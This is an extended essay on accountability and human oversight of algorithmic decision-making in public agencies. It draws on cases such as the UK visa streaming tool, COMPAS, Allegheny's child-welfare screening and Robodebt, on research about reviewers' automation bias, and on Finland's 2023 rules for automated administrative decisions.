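From 2015, UK Visas and Immigration, part of the Home Office, used software to rate visa applications as Green, Amber or Red, for low, medium or high risk, and a caseworker then decided each one. Gualdi and Cordella, in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making*, report that 96% of Green applicants received a visa, compared with 81% of Amber and 49% of Red. The software used nationality as one of its criteria, and critics said it gave white applicants faster treatment. The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory, saying that it only sorted applications and that people made the decisions.

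The gap between those approval rates doesn't prove that the ratings swayed anyone, since Red applications may have been weaker to begin with. The working conditions are stronger evidence, because they encouraged caseworkers to agree with the rating even though they were formally free to disagree. Managers expected a caseworker to decide 75 Green, 35 Amber or 25 Red cases a day, which in a seven-and-a-half-hour day leaves six minutes for a Green case and eighteen for a Red one. Managers were also not expected to review decisions that matched the rating, so a caseworker who refused a Red application could move on to the next, while one who approved it had to be ready to justify the choice.

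Gualdi and Cordella's other case is American. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty after his arrest in Wisconsin in 2013 for driving a car involved in a shooting, and received a six-year sentence. The judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether someone will reoffend. One COMPAS scale, for violent reoffending, works roughly like this:

score = −(w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational education) + (w₅ × history of non-compliance)

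Each weight w depends on how strongly that item was associated with violent reoffending in past data. A young man with an early first arrest therefore starts with a high score before anyone considers what he is like. Loomis objected that the court had judged him by the behaviour of people who resembled him, and that he could not examine the program because its workings were the company's property. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal because the score was only one factor among several. A concurring opinion added that judges may "consider" such a score but not "rely" on it. That distinction is hard to enforce because it depends on what the judge was thinking.

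Gualdi and Cordella conclude that software and legal rules combine into an assemblage that follows the logic of neither. They argue that people and technology share responsibility for what it produces, so the process has to be accountable as a whole. In a later chapter, *Artificial intelligence to support public sector decision-making* (2024), they call this "entangled accountability".

Gualdi and Cordella's account is convincing as a description of visa decisions, because nobody could explain a refusal by looking only at the caseworker or only at the program. It is much less convincing about who should answer for those decisions. A rating tool can't explain itself to a forum or suffer consequences, so it can't be accountable in Bovens's sense. If a third of the responsibility for a wrongful refusal belongs to the software, nobody answers for that third. Their practical advice, to open the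 algorithm to scrutiny and examine every step of the process, doesn't depend on giving the software a share.

### The reply that gaps are a design choice

Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson take nearly the opposite view in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people overlook because they have mistaken a machine for a moral agent. Penalties influence officials because people reliably dislike losing money, rank or liberty. A developer can make a program respond to penalties too, but can remove that response just as easily, so an agency can't build a system of accountability on it. Schmitz and Bryson deny that AI inevitably produces ethics sinks. Where one appears, somebody designed the technology or the institution badly, and they want such designs to count as plain negligence. Their framework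 has three steps:

1. Maintain clear and just human lines of accountability for every decision that AI affects.
2. Ensure that people can verify that the system is working correctly.
3. Introduce AI only where it does not hinder a bureaucracy's legitimacy or its stewardship.

An accountable official needs both something to lose and room to use their own judgement. A crumple zone is someone who has something to lose but no room to use their own judgement, and the word "just" in the first step rules out naming such a person as responsible.

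According to Schmitz and Bryson, a person can verify what a model produces without knowing what happens inside it. If a system highlights the points on which two documents disagree, an official can check the result by reading both.

Legitimacy here means faithfully carrying out what elected legislators have decided, and stewardship means keeping public institutions stable and capable over the long term. Stewardship depends partly on officials having different moral outlooks, so that some of them will question a bad instruction or report it. If one system replaces hundreds of officials, it may carry out the law more consistently, but it may also carry out a bad instruction more consistently. Australia's compliance officers used to phone people before raising a debt and might hear a reason to hesitate, which can't happen when a program averages income instead.

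The visa case supports this reply. The Home Office could have asked caseworkers for reasons when they agreed with a rating as well as when they disagreed. It could have set lower targets, or shown caseworkers which facts had produced a Red rating. Nothing about the technology prevented any of this. The Dutch benefits office had similar choices.

Schmitz and Bryson are too confident when they say that checking a system's outputs is always feasible in a bureaucracy. A comparison of two documents is easy to check because the answer is on the page. A fraud score is a prediction, and investigators learn whether it was right only by investigating, so they never find out about the claims they leave alone. The framework is also a conceptual argument, which Schmitz and Bryson do not test on an agency that has adopted it. It does establish that blaming the algorithm is a poor excuse for anyone who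 had a say in how the agency would use it.

### What engineers ask of a controller

Nancy Leveson works on aircraft, spacecraft and other complex systems, a field that had to deal with automation decades before benefits agencies did. Her *Engineering a Safer World* treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents can happen even when no part breaks, if the parts interact in a way that nobody has prevented. The work therefore begins with constraints, which are limits the system must never cross. For example, a passenger train must not move while a door is open. An equivalent for a benefits agency might be that no payment stops before the claimant has had a chance to reply.

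Someone then has to enforce each constraint. Leveson divides this work between levels, in what she calls a safety control structure. One group might analyse hazards, while its manager makes sure it has the skills, resources and authority it needs. Senior management sets the budget and checks that people use the results. Each level must give the one below it the means to do its job, which is close to van den Hoven's point about Friday's payments.

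Whoever or whatever does the controlling, at any level, must meet four conditions, which Dobbe sets out for AI:

- **A goal.** The controller knows what to achieve and which constraints to enforce.
- **The power to act.** The controller can change the state of the system.
- **A working model.** The controller understands how the process behaves and how actions affect it. A human controller also needs to understand how the AI behaves.
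- **The ability to observe.** The controller can find out what state the system is in.

Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing about safety management with nuclear power in mind, give almost the same list under different names.

Observation can easily fail. Leveson describes accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which operators received a signal that a valve had responded to their command when it had not. The signal showed only that power had reached the valve. A monthly count of the cases investigators have closed has the same weakness. It shows that they did some work, but not whether the right families kept their money.

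The conditions also help classify earlier failures. HMRC's investigators lacked the ability to observe, the Dutch staff bound by instructions lacked the power to act, and those who did not understand the risk scores lacked a working model. Dobbe thinks the working model should also have included what a false accusation does to a family's finances and health, because designers who had thought about that would have seen the need for a proper route of appeal.

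Meeting such conditions makes a person able to prevent harm and makes it fair to blame them if they don't, but it doesn't make them want to prevent it. Some of the officials who could have stopped Robodebt knew what was wrong with it.

### What Dutch professionals mentioned, and what they left out

Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024), in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, asked whether people who work with machine learning systems think about safety as Leveson does. In eleven interviews, they spoke with twelve Dutch public professionals from ten organisations. Some built or managed these systems, and others worked for bodies that supervise them. The interviewers asked broadly about risks and how to reduce them, then compared the answers with Leveson's concepts.

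Many comments were about the conditions for responsibility, though people did not put it that way. One person remarked that no minister had an affinity for data science, although ministers were answerable for departments that used it. Another thought that whoever is responsible for an accident should have had the chance to prevent it. Several said that an official without training cannot meaningfully check a system's output. One worried that agencies would hire cheaper staff to watch a system that seemed to work, until nobody could do the task by hand. Agencies also lost knowledge when consultants' contracts ended.

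Responsibilities could overlap as well as be missing. One interviewee described colleagues who know they share a responsibility, so each assumes that "it will probably be all right". In another case, a citizen kept receiving wrong decisions because one organisation interpreted data differently from the organisation that had supplied it. The organisations found the cause only when everyone met to discuss it.

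Interviewees complained that checklists encourage people to tick boxes and stop thinking. They also described a fear of blame, and one said that an organisation which tries hard to be transparent will be "punished most". Safety researchers propose a just culture as an answer to this fear, but the interviewees' organisations evidently did not have one yet.

Delfos and colleagues also looked for what was missing, and found four things:

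- explicit safety goals and constraints
- a habit of designing for wider causes, such as the social practices that make data biased in the first place
- worked-out safety control structures
- any recognition that systems drift towards higher risk

An institution, like an official, can be given a title without matching powers. They give an example concerning control structures, which comes from outside the interviews. The Dutch parliament made the Data Protection Authority the country's "algorithm watchdog" without extending its legal mandate, which still came from data protection law.

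Drift may be the most important omission, because it can weaken a good arrangement after its launch. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen found that safeguards tend to decay, especially when an organisation is under pressure to cut costs. If nothing goes wrong for a while, people forget what a safeguard was for and start to see it as waste. HMRC's decision to drop its payroll check fits the pattern, as does the spread of the Dutch risk scores to new purposes. Overseers can drift too. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, a US congressional committee blamed the regulator's grossly insufficient oversight as well as Boeing's engineers and managers.

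The study is better evidence of what worried these twelve people than of what they failed to understand. Nobody asked them about drift, so their silence may mean only that the subject didn't come up. Delfos and colleagues also sorted the answers with categories taken largely from Leveson's theory, so the answers were likely to seem to fit it. They acknowledge that their method cannot show that hers is the best theory or the only suitable one. Still, the omissions are plausibly real, because people asked about risk tend to describe systems as they are now, and drift develops later.

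### Testing the named official

The philosophers' conditions and the engineers' conditions line up fairly well.

| What a responsible person needs | What a controller needs | How a system or its setting can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | A goal, including limits (a partial match only) | Staff chase a target and treat a score as a judgement |
| Freedom and control | The power to act | Quotas, contracts or the lack of a fallback make overruling impractical |
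| Knowledge of what an action will cause | A working model of the process | The supplier keeps the workings secret, or retraining changes them |
| Knowledge of what is happening | The ability to observe | Errors surface months later on appeal, or never |

Moral agency has no real equivalent in engineering. A thermostat has a goal, can switch the heating on, follows a crude model of the room and reads the temperature, but it isn't morally responsible if the house is cold. The engineers' list is more useful on knowledge, where it separates understanding how a system works from knowing what it is doing. An official may understand an AI model well without knowing what it did last week, or receive excellent weekly figures without knowing how to interpret them.

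The head of investigations at the benefits agency is assigned to monitor the fraud model and is allowed to switch it off. She is already a moral agent, and her title gives her a duty and, on paper, some authority. Nearly everything else she needs in order to be responsible depends on arrangements that don't come with the title.

The person named as responsible needs a more specific goal than "monitor the model". She needs to know what she must prevent and how many false alarms are too many. Otherwise she will probably judge the model by the number her superiors already ask about, which is likely to be money recovered.

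The named person has the power to switch the model off, but if she still has to meet the same recovery target, she will hesitate to use it, and a successor may forget that it exists. With the model off, investigators picking claims at random would find only about a tenth as many wrong ones as they would with it on. The agency could make the power usable by agreeing on a fallback method in advance and suspending the target while the model is off.

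The person named as responsible depends on the supplier for a working understanding of the system. She needs to know what the score means, which facts raise it, where the system performs badly, and what changed in the latest version, more than she needs the source code. Unless the agency's contract obliges the supplier to tell her these things, she has to guess.

The responsible person can spot a large change in the overall results within a month, but she may need longer to detect unfair treatment of a small group. Investigators do about 417 checks a month, and if the supplier is right, about 333 of them will find nothing wrong. A rise to 360 would stand out. But suppose 30 checks fall on a small group, such as recent immigrants. She would expect 24 to find nothing wrong. If 27 do, the model may be treating that group unfairly, or the result may be chance, since 27 or more would occur in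 about one month in eight anyway. She has to collect figures for longer to tell which, and the checks continue in the meantime.

She also can't see what the model misses. About 1,000 wrong claims remain among the 95,000 that nobody checks. If investigators checked 500 of those 95,000 at random, they would expect to find about five wrong claims, too few to tell much about whether the model is getting worse. Checking enough claims would take far more of the investigators' time, which comes out of the same budget as the checks that recover money. A manager looking for savings could easily cut the random checks, so the director who signs the deployment decision would do well to write the number of them into it.

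## Is a human reviewer enough, and what should an agency prove first?

The head of investigations works from monthly totals, so she relies on her staff to notice when the fraud model has picked out the wrong family. Many laws rely on the same safeguard, allowing an agency to use an algorithm as long as an official looks at its output in each case and can correct or stop it. This is what human oversight usually means in practice. It is appealing because it seems to combine a machine's consistency with the judgement of someone who can see what is unusual about a case. Whether officials can do this job is an empirical question, and the laws seldom cite evidence on it.

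### What 41 policies expect of a reviewer

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public sector algorithms. He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, and read academic and news coverage of AI regulation. He also looked for what vendors and managers had published about two controversial kinds of American risk tool, those that criminal courts use and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. In the end he had 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about the risk tools. He sorted them by the main principle each one applied to human oversight:

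- Twenty, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The best known is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Twelve of these give people a right to have a human reconsider the decision afterwards.
- Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Allegheny County, for example, stressed that supervisors could overrule its tool's score.
- Seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines it precisely, but they suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

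The counts show that very different governments made the same assumption. Green chose some of the documents because the tools were controversial, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common each approach is worldwide.

Green thinks the assumption is mostly false, and this is the first of the two flaws he identifies. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a clerk who approves whatever the software proposes. A right to reconsideration helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and it comes after the decision has already hurt them. Giving reviewers real discretion often makes decisions worse. Police in London judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. When American judges overrule risk scores, they often do so to detain people whose scores favoured release, and they tend to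 treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The extra conditions for "meaningful" review don't help much. In some experiments, explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong, and training reduces over-reliance without eliminating it.

The second flaw is that the promise of a reviewer makes people comfortable with tools they should reject and makes the reviewer easy to blame, a role Elish calls the moral crumple zone. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green finds a similar evasion in the Loomis case, where the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score. There is no reason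 to show a judge a score that must never change a sentence. If the score may change one, the court has to ask whether it is good enough, even if the judge is free to disregard it.

Green's argument for the second flaw is mainly about incentives, and it would still have some force if reviewers were fairly competent. His argument for the first depends on experiments, whose results are more mixed than his summary suggests.

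### Experiments on people who check algorithms

Researchers first studied automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. People show this bias when they follow an automated system despite available information that it is wrong, or fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Much of the early work was on pilots in highly automated cockpits. Later studies of forecasting found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's good advice after seeing it make a mistake.

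*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments on automation bias. Participants received a prediction, which they were told came from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people deferred no more to the algorithm than to the expert. But in the second, they followed advice from either source more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, which the paper calls selective adherence. This is a problem for human oversight, because a reviewer who questions only surprising advice will let through errors that match common prejudices.

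The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness may fade, and it may never have existed in countries that had no such scandal.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger test by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Before that, 528 members of the public had acted as applicants for jobs and loans. They added up numbers for five minutes, then decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers trained a "generic" model that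 used gender and nationality to predict how applicants would perform, and a "fair" version that left them out.

Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants, and their own pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. One group of 460 decided alone, 474 received advice from the fair model, and 477 received advice from the generic model. The researchers told the people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

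People can often disregard a model's advice and still pass on its bias. Even when a model graded one applicant much higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. But the advice still changed whom they chose. Professionals working alone had favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic model also led to more discrimination against Italians, and the fair one did not remove the nationality bias.

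Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 participants, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The interviewees asked for guidance on when to overrule the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), a Joint Research Centre summary for policymakers, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Few officials who review benefit claims can have such data, because nobody investigates the claims they clear.

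Two newer studies are closer to work with language models. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and details such as names and club memberships signalled their race. Participants made one selection without AI, then others with AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the bias in the advice. The researchers simulated the advice to control how biased it was, which made the comparison clean but left out any wording from a real system that might have made people more cautious.

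In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of computer scientists and psychologists checked a language model's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline marks, or on the kinds of answer the model was bad at marking. The workshops were about interface design and did not measure how many errors people caught. Still, anyone who checks machine-written casework is likely to recognise the problem. The British social worker whose Copilot summary was badly wrong could spot the error only by reading the text, which takes up some of the time the summary was supposed to save.

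### Why hotline staff in Pennsylvania did better

The strongest evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a software fault. Since August 2016, staff on Allegheny County's child abuse hotline have seen the Screening Tool's score, from 1 to 20, when they decide whether a caller's report needs an investigation. For a time the software wrongly read some entries in families' records as zero, so some scores were too low or too high. Nobody could ethically have shown staff wrong scores on purpose. Using data on 11,802 calls, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did.

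Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underrated ones for investigation and about 30% of the others. They seem to have noticed a real difference between the calls, because after visiting the family, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underrated calls, compared with 15% of the rest.

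Staff were clearly worse at noticing when a score was too high than when it was too low. Below the top of the scale, overrated families fared about the same as correctly rated ones. At the top, the screen marked a call as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. They investigated 66% of all calls marked this way and 57% of those the software had marked by mistake. That is a real difference, but most of the mistakenly labelled families were still investigated. This weakens the case for citing Allegheny as proof that reviewers protect families from false accusations.

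"Mistaken" here means different from the score the model should have produced, so the study can't show how well staff would catch errors by a model working as designed.

Studies of race compare different things, so their results are easy to misread. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The tool would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and staff reduced it to 9 points. An Associated Press investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the tool alone would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children. According to a summary by the research group GroupLens (2022), one worker checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse,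 and thought a prison term from ten years earlier was irrelevant to a child's safety now.

Other studies compare how well staff did with and without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear change in racial disparities. Rittenhouse (2026), with two co-authors who had helped build the tool, found that it narrowed the gap between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home. Their involvement calls for some caution, but a separate field experiment, *Better Together* (2025), points the same way. Child protection workers who had access to a risk score were less likely to investigate low-risk Black children disproportionately. A low score may have countered a stereotype that workers would otherwise have relied on. Together these results suggest that human oversight can work about as well as one could hope, with staff correcting the tool's bias and the tool correcting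 some of theirs.

This most likely worked in Allegheny but not in the Joint Research Centre's experiment because the hotline staff knew things the software did not. They had taken the call, and they could open the county's records and see the entries that the software had misread. The Joint Research Centre deliberately gave its professionals the same facts about applicants that it gave the generic model. They had no independent grounds for thinking the model was wrong, so when they overruled it they could draw only on their own preferences. The hotline staff also had years of practice and had learned to judge calls before the tool existed, whereas the recruiters in the experiment had to predict how many sums a stranger would get right, and the bankers how much money a stranger would return in a game.

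That practice may not last. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of child abuse hotline staff, found that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than those who had made decisions before the tool arrived. As the experienced workers retire, the agency could lose much of its protection even if its rules stay the same.

### What a good review depends on

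Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, bring this research together in a framework that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers in 2025. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a reviewer's presence counts for nothing on its own. They treat monitoring as a problem of picking out a signal from noise, and set three conditions for it:

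- The information must be available. A hotline worker who can open the records meets this condition, and a bank employee who sees only what the model saw does not.
- The reviewer must be able to notice it. A warning on the fourth screen of a case file is available, but a tired official may never reach it.
- The reviewer must interpret it correctly, which takes experience, clear standards for what counts as an error, and feedback on past decisions.

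Noticing a mistake helps only if the reviewer has the authority, skill, willingness and time to correct it. British visa caseworkers had the authority to depart from a Red rating, but their daily targets made it hard to do so often. Faas and colleagues cite Sterz and others, who say that an effective overseer needs knowledge and power as well as self-control and the right intentions. A person who checks hundreds of correct outputs in a row may lose the last two.

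The framework also separates three layers of oversight. One official corrects individual outputs in real time. Another looks at results in bulk and can have the system retrained or redesigned, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. Each can catch problems the others miss. Six months of totals might show that a model flags recent immigrants slightly too often, which no single file would show. But only someone reading the file would see that one claimant's payslips prove her right.

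Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in showed that two people were formally overseeing the same system and that each might leave the work to the other. The template is useful and inexpensive, but the trials showed only that it helps people spot gaps on paper. Nobody has yet compared agencies that used it with those that did not.

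### Putting a number on the reviewer

A pensions agency has a model that flags 1,000 claims for investigation, but 200 of those claims have nothing wrong with them. Reviewers check every flag before any investigation. They catch 30% of the mistaken flags but also wrongly clear 5% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong flags | Right flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer clears the claim | 60 | 40 | 100 |
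| Claim goes to investigation | 140 | 760 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The reviewers spare 60 households, but 140 still face a wrongful check and the agency misses 40 cases it should have looked into. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how a check affects people. If payments continue during an investigation, the agency may reasonably care more about the 40 missed cases. If payments stop, the 140 households are the urgent problem, and changing the rule that stops payments would be better than hoping for more accurate reviewers.

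A manager who knows that reviewers cleared 10% of flags, but not which flags were wrong, can tell almost nothing about the quality of their reviews. Reviewers who cleared every tenth claim without reading it would have the same rate, but they would clear about 20 wrong flags and 80 right ones. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This test can catch a reviewer who approves everything, but not one who disagrees at random or out of prejudice, and it gives staff a reason to disagree for show.

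The agency should also compare the reviewers with a cheaper fix, such as dropping the 100 flags with the lowest scores. If half of those flags were wrong, this would spare 50 households and miss 50 cases, almost as good a result as the reviewers achieve, for hardly any money. If 60 were wrong, the reviewers would add nothing to accuracy. They might still be worth having, perhaps because claimants want someone to hear them out, but the agency couldn't call them a safeguard against error.

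The agency can find out most of this before launch by giving reviewers old claims whose outcomes it knows but hides from them. The test needs to be fairly large. If reviewers caught 30% of 200 wrong flags, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. With only 40 wrong flags, it would be about 14 points, and the agency could hardly tell a poor reviewer from a decent one. Staff who know they are being tested will probably also try harder than usual, so the agency would need to include some known cases in the normal workload after launch.

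### Green's two stages

Green wants to require this kind of evidence before an agency can use an algorithm, at least where the stakes are high. His proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, moves the main decision from the reviewer to the agency's leadership.

In the first stage the agency writes a report justifying the algorithm. It must begin with red lines, meaning uses that no amount of accuracy or supervision could make acceptable. Green's examples are facial recognition and predictive policing. If the use isn't one of these, the agency asks how much the decision depends on individual judgement, and how far it can trust the algorithm. Trust here has nothing to do with how staff feel about it. It requires rigorous tests for accuracy and fairness on the actual task, and openness about the code, the training data and how the developers built it. The higher the stakes, the stricter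 the tests. The answers lead to different defaults:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is not trustworthy | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| Algorithm is trustworthy | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

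The table is more useful for assessing separate steps than whole schemes. Ranking pension claims by the chance of an error is close to pure prediction, and a well-tested model might do most of it. Deciding whether a parent was grossly negligent, as Dutch officials did, requires judgement about one person's circumstances, so a model's good score on the first task doesn't justify using it for the second. Robodebt's averaging would have failed on trustworthiness early in testing.

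If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must also show that they do it well. Green proposes starting with laypeople in a laboratory, because such experiments are quick and cheap, then testing the officials who will do the job. It may be worth having reviewers write down a provisional decision before they see the algorithm's advice, which has improved results in some studies. The report must also explain how the agency will keep monitoring its reviewers, for example by checking whether they overrule the algorithm more often for one racial group. Green found no policy in his survey that required testing people and the algorithm together before launch.

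In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body has approved it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A city department that wants surveillance technology must report on its intended use and effects, and the council discusses the report at an open meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the procedure they already follow for new regulations. They publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how the final version responds to them, and a court can later examine whether they took the comments seriously.

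### Designing for overseers who fail

Johann Laux, a legal scholar who also contributed to the 2026 framework, shares these doubts about reviewers but responds to them differently. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and that democracies have long experience with powerful people who have these faults. Democracies hold periodic elections, divide powers and let courts review decisions rather than rely on finding better people. Laux draws six principles for overseeing AI from this tradition: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence for each institution, justiciability with accountability, and transparency.

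At the pensions agency, justification could mean that reviewers give reasons for accepting a flag as well as for rejecting one. A periodical mandate might move reviewers to other work after a year or two, before checking the model becomes routine. Two people could decide the hardest cases together, provided each records a view before hearing the other's. Otherwise, each may leave the thinking to the other. Under limited competence, the manager accountable for recovering money would not also set the reviewers' targets.

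Laux also distinguishes constitutive oversight, which forms part of a decision, from corrective oversight, which corrects one. If a pension can't stop until an official signs, the oversight is constitutive, and a careless signature does direct harm. If the software stops the payment and an official may restore it, the oversight is corrective, and much depends on how soon the official finds out. An agency should therefore make sure that the first official has time for each case and that the second receives complaints quickly and reliably.

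Laux's principles come from democratic theory, and their effect on error rates needs to be tested, but they fill a gap in Green's proposal. A trial before launch can establish that reviewers catch 30% of wrong flags, but it can't stop that figure from falling to 10% when the backlog grows. That is when rotation, recorded reasons and an independent manager would help.

### Delay, capture and the fallible official

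Public approval is slow, and the delay can harm people. If a risk score does lead staff to investigate fewer low-risk Black children, each month of hearings means more families are investigated unnecessarily. Delay will do the most harm when the tool is good and the agency's present practice is bad. But the Dutch benefits office spent years using a risk model it had put together over one long weekend, and a few months of delay would have done far less harm than those years of use.

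Software updates make the problem of delay worse. If a supplier changes its model every few months and each version needs a new vote, the agency will either run an outdated model or stop telling the council about changes. It would be better for the council to approve the task, the tests and the maximum error rates. New versions could then go into use once they pass the same tests, and only a new purpose or a worse result would need another vote. The council could also approve a small trial on weaker evidence, provided payments continued during the trial.

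The danger of capture is harder to deal with. Public meetings favour people with time, confidence and organised friends, and benefit claimants suspected of fraud have few of these. Vendors and agencies will be well prepared. Green's own examples show how unequal the two sides can be. When the European Commission was drafting its AI Act, 62 civil society organisations called for red lines, but the proposal classed most of the uses they objected to as high-risk and permitted them. American cities banned police facial recognition only after campaigners overcame strong resistance from agencies.

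Approval is also only as good as the information behind it. A Cabinet committee, about as accountable a body as Australia has, approved Robodebt on the basis of a proposal that did not mention averaging. An elected council could be misled in the same way, and the agency could later cite the vote in its defence. Green's second stage therefore depends heavily on his first. A council is much harder to mislead if an outside body runs the tests, or at least repeats them, and the agency publishes the catch rates along with the conclusions. Opponents who lose the vote will then also have evidence to take to court. These measures don't protect an unpopular minority from a majority that understands the errors and accepts them. Only rights that a council can't vote away can do that, which is a good argument for having some red lines in law.

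The most serious objection is that officials make mistakes without any algorithm. Before Allegheny had its tool, 63% of the investigations that staff ordered ended without the family being accepted for services or connected to an existing case, compared with 56% afterwards. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Germans and Italians each said they preferred applicants of their own nationality before seeing any advice. Green accepts evidence that algorithms often predict more accurately than public servants do. Yet under his table, an agency should usually carry on with people alone where nobody has shown a benefit, however badly those people are doing. An agency that can't afford a trial may carry on that way for years.

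There is a case for putting the burden of proof on the algorithm, because an official's mistaken idea affects one caseload and colleagues may disagree with it, whereas a model's mistake is applied to everyone. But this justifies a demand for evidence only if the evidence also covers the alternative. The pensions agency should test staff alone, the model alone, and staff with the model on its old claims. Suppose that staff alone would have found as many genuine errors but sent investigators to 300 blameless households. Then 140 is a great improvement, even with reviewers who miss most of the model's mistakes. If staff alone would have sent investigators to only 90, the agency has no case for the model on accuracy, and reviewers would have to improve enough to catch more than half of its wrong flags just to match staff alone.

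## How does Finnish law fix responsibility before an automated system starts?

Green's institutional oversight is a proposal, but Finland has had binding rules with a similar purpose since 1 May 2023. Before a Finnish authority uses software to decide cases, it must write down who is responsible for what, have someone check that the software's rules are lawful, and publish a formal decision to start using it. The law requires much less evidence than Green's proposal would, and it covers automated decision-making but not decision support.

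### Why Finland needed a law

Section 118 of the Finnish constitution makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of their own official acts. Anyone who suffers a loss or a violation of rights through an unlawful act can seek the official's punishment, as well as damages from the official or the public body. In *Virkavastuu julkishallinnon muuttuvassa toimintaympäristössä*, a study for the Finnish government, Mäntylä, Karjalainen and colleagues (2022) divide this official responsibility into criminal, compensatory and administrative forms. They say its ultimate purpose is to strengthen public trust in the administration.

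If software refuses a benefit and nobody looks at the file, no official has acted in that case, so section 118 has nothing to apply to. Siivonen explains in a University of Lapland thesis that lawmakers could not accept a constitutional provision losing its meaning. They therefore attached responsibility to the official acts of putting the system into use and maintaining it. An official who approves a wrong rule for calculating income can be held responsible for approving it, even though software made every decision that followed.

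Finnish agencies automated procedures before the law adequately covered them. In several opinions from 2018 and 2019, parliament's Constitutional Law Committee pointed out that general administrative law left many questions about automation open. It asked the government to examine whether the existing rules secured good administration, legal protection and the responsibility of officials. The Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice, who both oversee the legality of authorities' actions, found that automated procedures at the Tax Administration and at Kela, the social insurance institution, lacked the necessary legal basis. This history comes from Hallintovaliokunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö HaVM 39/2022 vp*, the report in which parliament's Administration Committee revised the government's bill.

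EU law was another reason to legislate. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a member state can authorise solely automated decisions with serious effects only through a law that includes suitable safeguards. The Constitutional Law Committee thought data protection rules were not enough, because they do not guarantee good administration.

### Which decisions software may make

Parliament added the new rules to two existing statutes. *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023) amends one of them, the Administrative Procedure Act, to let software decide a matter if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do.

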